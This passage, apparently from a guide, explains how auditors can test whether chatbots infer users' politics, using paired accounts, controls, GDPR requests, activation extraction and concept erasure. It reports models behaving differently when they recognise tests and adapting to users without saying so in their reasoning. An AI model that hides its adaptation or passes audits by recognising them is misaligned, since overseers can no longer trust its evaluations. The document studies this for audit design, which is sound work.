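Other tests do not use the formula. In a paired randomization test, the auditor repeatedly swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs and checks how often this produces a difference as large as the one observed. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare whole sets of answers by their similarity in meaning. Their method needs no access to the model's internals and estimates both the size of a difference and its statistical significance.

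An audit also has to count refusals as results. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that, in conversations about abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. An audit that discarded refusals would have missed this difference.

### An audit of one-sentence memories

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports an audit much like this one, but with memories of a sentence or two instead of whole histories. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each model had a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question, so any change had to come from the model's choice among them. Hagar compared nine memories with a no-memory condition and repeated each combination of model, question and condition ten times,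 for 3,000 answers.

The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the first three cited sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user identifies as a Democrat had a smaller effect in the other direction, which was not statistically significant compared with no memory.

Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It also shifted the sources to the right and made the models more likely to cite an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of its answers with this memory and 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited them, so an average across models would not accurately describe any one product.

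### Why the audit needs a positive control

A score of 50% could mean that the chatbot treats both users alike. It could also mean that memory was off, the classifier was poor, or the questions gave the chatbot no opportunity to slant its answers. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a positive control, a pair of users whose answers should differ. A placebo pair, whose histories differ only in something non-political, shows how much of the score comes from the chatbot mentioning users' interests.

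| Pair of users | What differs | Expected score if the chatbot doesn't tailor politically |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Climate march or wind farm protest | No higher than for the placebo pair |
| Placebo | Chess or pottery | About 50%, or more if the chatbot mentions hobbies |
| Positive control | An instruction to argue from a green or a conservative viewpoint | Well above 50% |

In Hagar's audit, a memory that the user liked a particular publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points, while a memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

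*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used pineapple on pizza as its control topic. All six systems adapted to the user's taste, including Google's Gemma, which refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers on abortion. Gemma's restraint on abortion therefore can't be explained by an inability to adapt or by a test that couldn't detect adaptation.

If a provider offers political tailoring only with explicit consent, accounts that have opted in would make a good positive control. Comparing them with accounts that have not would also test whether the consent setting works.

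A strong control shows only that the audit can detect large effects. To find the smallest effect it can detect, the auditor can mix deliberately slanted answers into a neutral set, starting at 5% and increasing the share until the classifier detects the slant.

### What a null result covers

Two of the memories in Hagar's study resembled Lena's situation because they gave a clue to the user's politics instead of naming a party. One described the user as a college professor, one of the most Democratic occupations in the United States, and the other as a real estate broker, one of the most Republican. Neither had a significant effect on the political balance of the sources, and the estimate for the broker was slightly to the left. The results were precise enough to rule out a rightward shift for the broker as large as the one for the declared Republican.

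This is some evidence that a single weak clue doesn't change which sources these models cite. But Hagar tested only the sources, not the wording of the answers, and a year of chats contains many clues that may point the same way. Hagar also ran the models in separate open-source software, so the result may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude as people use them.

A null result on one topic may not hold for another. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, DeepSeek refused to take a position in 76% of its answers on abortion, but usually answered questions about Catalan independence and adapted to most users' views. Results also change between model versions. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only the conservative ones.

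Auditors therefore have to repeat an audit after major updates and know which version is running. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a check for services that resell access to a model. The check sends the same simple multiple-choice questions many times to the reseller's service and to a trusted reference, then compares how often each option comes up. An auditor could use the same method to check whether the public gets the version the provider submitted for inspection.

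Audits with real users avoid the artificial histories. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a study design in which volunteers upload their ChatGPT memories and put 13 prepared questions to their own chatbot. This tests memories that built up naturally, but the researchers can't assign people's politics at random, so if left-wing volunteers get different answers, the reason may be their age or job.

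### Finding out what the service has stored

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Lena can ask the provider for a copy of her personal data, which it usually has to send within a month. This right covers conclusions about her, such as a note that she "probably votes Green". The right to data portability in Article 20 covers only data she provided, which European regulators interpret as excluding what the provider has inferred. A download button in the settings may export only what Article 20 requires, so she should ask explicitly for inferences, summaries and advertising categories.

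An auditor can make the same request for a test account. Because the auditor wrote the account's whole history, any political label in the reply must come from the service. The auditor can compare the reply with the memory page in the settings and with what the chatbot prints when asked for everything it has been given about the user. Willison discovered ChatGPT's hidden summary by asking the chatbot in this way. If the chatbot has been given information about the user that isn't in the reply, the reply is incomplete.

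Exports can omit important records. The donated ChatGPT data, for example, didn't include the summaries compiled in the background. A provider's reply to a data request may also leave out safety logs, backups, or the lists of numbers a service uses to find related old chats. The provider can withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. It may also overlook a political label because the model wrote it in a free-text note and nobody searched for it.

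The service's answers can reveal some of what is missing from the documents. The auditor can delete the political messages from both test accounts, wait until the provider says the deletion is complete, and run the paired audit again. If the classifier can still distinguish the accounts, the service has probably kept some information from the messages. If it can't, the service may still have kept the data without using them.

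### Extracting the model's picture of the user

The promise that a model never forms political inferences is much harder to check. In September 2026, Holmov and colleagues published a method for extracting what a model has inferred about its user. It uses two copies of the same model. The first reads a conversation, and a matrix A compresses its activations at the last token, h, into 128 numbers:

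v = A h.

The second copy doesn't see the conversation. It gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, for example about political orientation, while a matrix B adds the 128 numbers to its own activations, g:

g′ = g + B v.

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy assigns each answer roughly the same probability as the model does after reading the conversation. The second copy's only information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers.

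For Llama 3.1 8B, probes using these numbers predicted the model's answers about 13 attributes almost as well as probes using all 4,096 activations, with average F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.70. When the researchers edited these numbers to steer the model towards a different value of an attribute, such as low instead of middle income, 78% of its answers about that attribute changed, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the full activations.

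However, the edits also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. If an auditor edited a user's political orientation and the answer about fuel taxes changed, the change might have come from the model also assuming a different income.

Auditors can use the method without knowing users' real politics. It learns from answers to direct questions, though, so it can show that the activations contain what the model needs to guess a user's politics, but not that the model makes that guess when the user only asks for a recipe.

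*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe activations without choosing the attributes in advance. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

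A description such as "probably a left-leaning user" would be a useful lead for an auditor, but not proof. The descriptions often contain false details, although their general themes are more reliable. The copy that writes them is also a language model, so if the activations represent only a vegan recipe and a cargo bike, it might draw the political conclusion itself.

### Why a failed search proves little

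An auditor may miss a political inference by searching for the wrong thing, as Holmov and colleagues did when they used probes for directly stated attributes in natural conversations. An auditor may also search in the wrong place. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which studies how models infer a conversation partner's expertise, reads every fourth layer of a large Llama model at the last token before the reply. This is reasonable, but it could miss an inference that the model makes only partway through its answer.

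A successful search is also ambiguous, because the probe itself may have learned to associate cargo bikes with green voters. Nobody can verify with current methods that a model never forms political inferences, so providers shouldn't promise it.

### Erasing the concept instead

A developer could instead try to remove political orientation from the activations and show that no classifier can recover it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that the common methods protect only against linear classifiers, which add up weighted activations as probes do.

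Suppose a model had two activations. For left-wing users they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for right-wing users they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four pairs equally common. Both groups have the same average, so a method that removes linear differences would change nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every left-wing user and −1 for every right-wing one. The later layers of a language model can do this kind of calculation.

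Nonlinear methods remove more of a concept than linear ones. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps only a chosen number of dimensions of the activations. Keeping fewer makes the concept harder to recover but leaves the model fewer dimensions for everything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a better balance between erasing a concept and keeping useful information, with mathematical guarantees that hold under stated conditions. One of its examples removes gender from BERT's activations while preserving information about people's professions. Removing users' politics from a chatbot that still has to discuss politics is a much harder task.

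Erasing a concept from a model can damage abilities that depend on it. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing the direction for negation from one layer of BERT reduced its accuracy on a related task from 59% to 45.7%. A chatbot without a representation of political orientation might be worse at explaining a party's programme.

Erasing information doesn't always harm performance on other tasks. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about language from numerical representations of Swiss court summaries. This made it easier to match summaries of the same case in different languages, except in one test where the matching was already perfect. But the paper warns that erasure may remove information other tasks need, so a developer would have to test a wide range of abilities afterwards.

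### Asking the model, and tests it may recognise

Asking the chatbot whether it has inferred Lena's politics would be a simpler test, but a weak one. A denial would be little evidence that it hasn't, because models that had clearly responded to stereotypes rarely named the group when users asked directly. If it guesses correctly, it may have worked out her politics only in response to the question.

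*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can report on their own activations. Researchers added the activations associated with one of 50 random words to a model's activations during a conversation, and the model noticed only some of the time. If a model can miss a concept that researchers inserted on purpose, it can also miss a political inference of its own.

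A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how it adapts to a user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the identities of 280 people, some famous and some invented. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 5 percentage points. Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of about 14,000 runs. The study didn't test political identity, but it shows that a model can adapt to a user without revealing this in its reasoning.

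Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI describes this as a model "acting more aligned because it knows it's in an alignment evaluation". A chatbot that tailored its answers less during tests would pass an audit it ought to fail. Comparing its answers to two users wouldn't reveal the problem, because both accounts would look like test accounts.

Models can recognise a political audit as a test. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind their survey questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Auditors should therefore phrase questions the way ordinary people do, such as "will this petrol thing cost me?", and spread them over several weeks among requests for recipes.

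The text descriptions of activations could also help a provider check whether its model recognises an auditor's questions as a test. Using these descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests even when it hardly ever said so, and the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

### What a regulator could demand

European data protection authorities already have much of the necessary power. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can carry out audits, demand any information they need for their work, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment.

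Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people, including large-scale processing of special-category data. Even a provider that argues it needn't assess this risk, because it doesn't process political opinions, must be able to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR, and it can hardly do so without having tested how its chatbot treats different users. An authority could reasonably expect the assessment to include a paired audit and to report the audit's positive control and the smallest effect it could have detected.

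To check an individual answer, an investigator needs the exact text the model received. Hagar's software records the system's instructions, the complete input to the model at each step, every use of a tool, and which memories the software selected and inserted. A regulator could demand the same records from a provider for a set of test accounts. Keeping them for all users would create a large new store of private conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against storing political opinions.

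Examining a model's activations requires deeper access. The provider could run the auditor's probes on its own computers and return only the results, so the model's weights never leave the company. The auditor would still have to check that the provider used the right model and didn't leave out inconvenient results.

Independent auditors would be more credible than a provider's own staff, especially if the authority chose them and the provider paid. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms and search engines, but this requirement covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as one. The AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to appoint independent experts to examine general-purpose models, including their source code. These examinations are for checking compliance with the Act and investigating systemic risks, so a breach of Article 9 of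 the GDPR wouldn't automatically justify one.

Auditors face the same restrictions on political data as the companies they examine. To test whether real conservatives and Greens get different answers, an auditor has to know the users' politics. Inferring their politics from their chats would repeat the practice under investigation. Even running Holmov and colleagues' method on a real user's conversation produces a political label for that person, which is special-category data.

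Testing with invented users avoids most of this difficulty, which is another reason to begin with a paired audit. Not knowing its users' politics therefore doesn't excuse a provider from testing. For studies of real users, auditors can ask volunteers for explicit consent, though people who agree to share their chats may not be typical. The AI Act's exception for detecting bias may help companies that test their own systems.

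The testing tools also need safeguards against misuse. Holmov and colleagues warn that their method could be used to profile users, since software that checks whether a model has inferred someone's politics also reveals what the model inferred. An authority that orders such a test should have it run on invented conversations where possible, and otherwise receive only totals.
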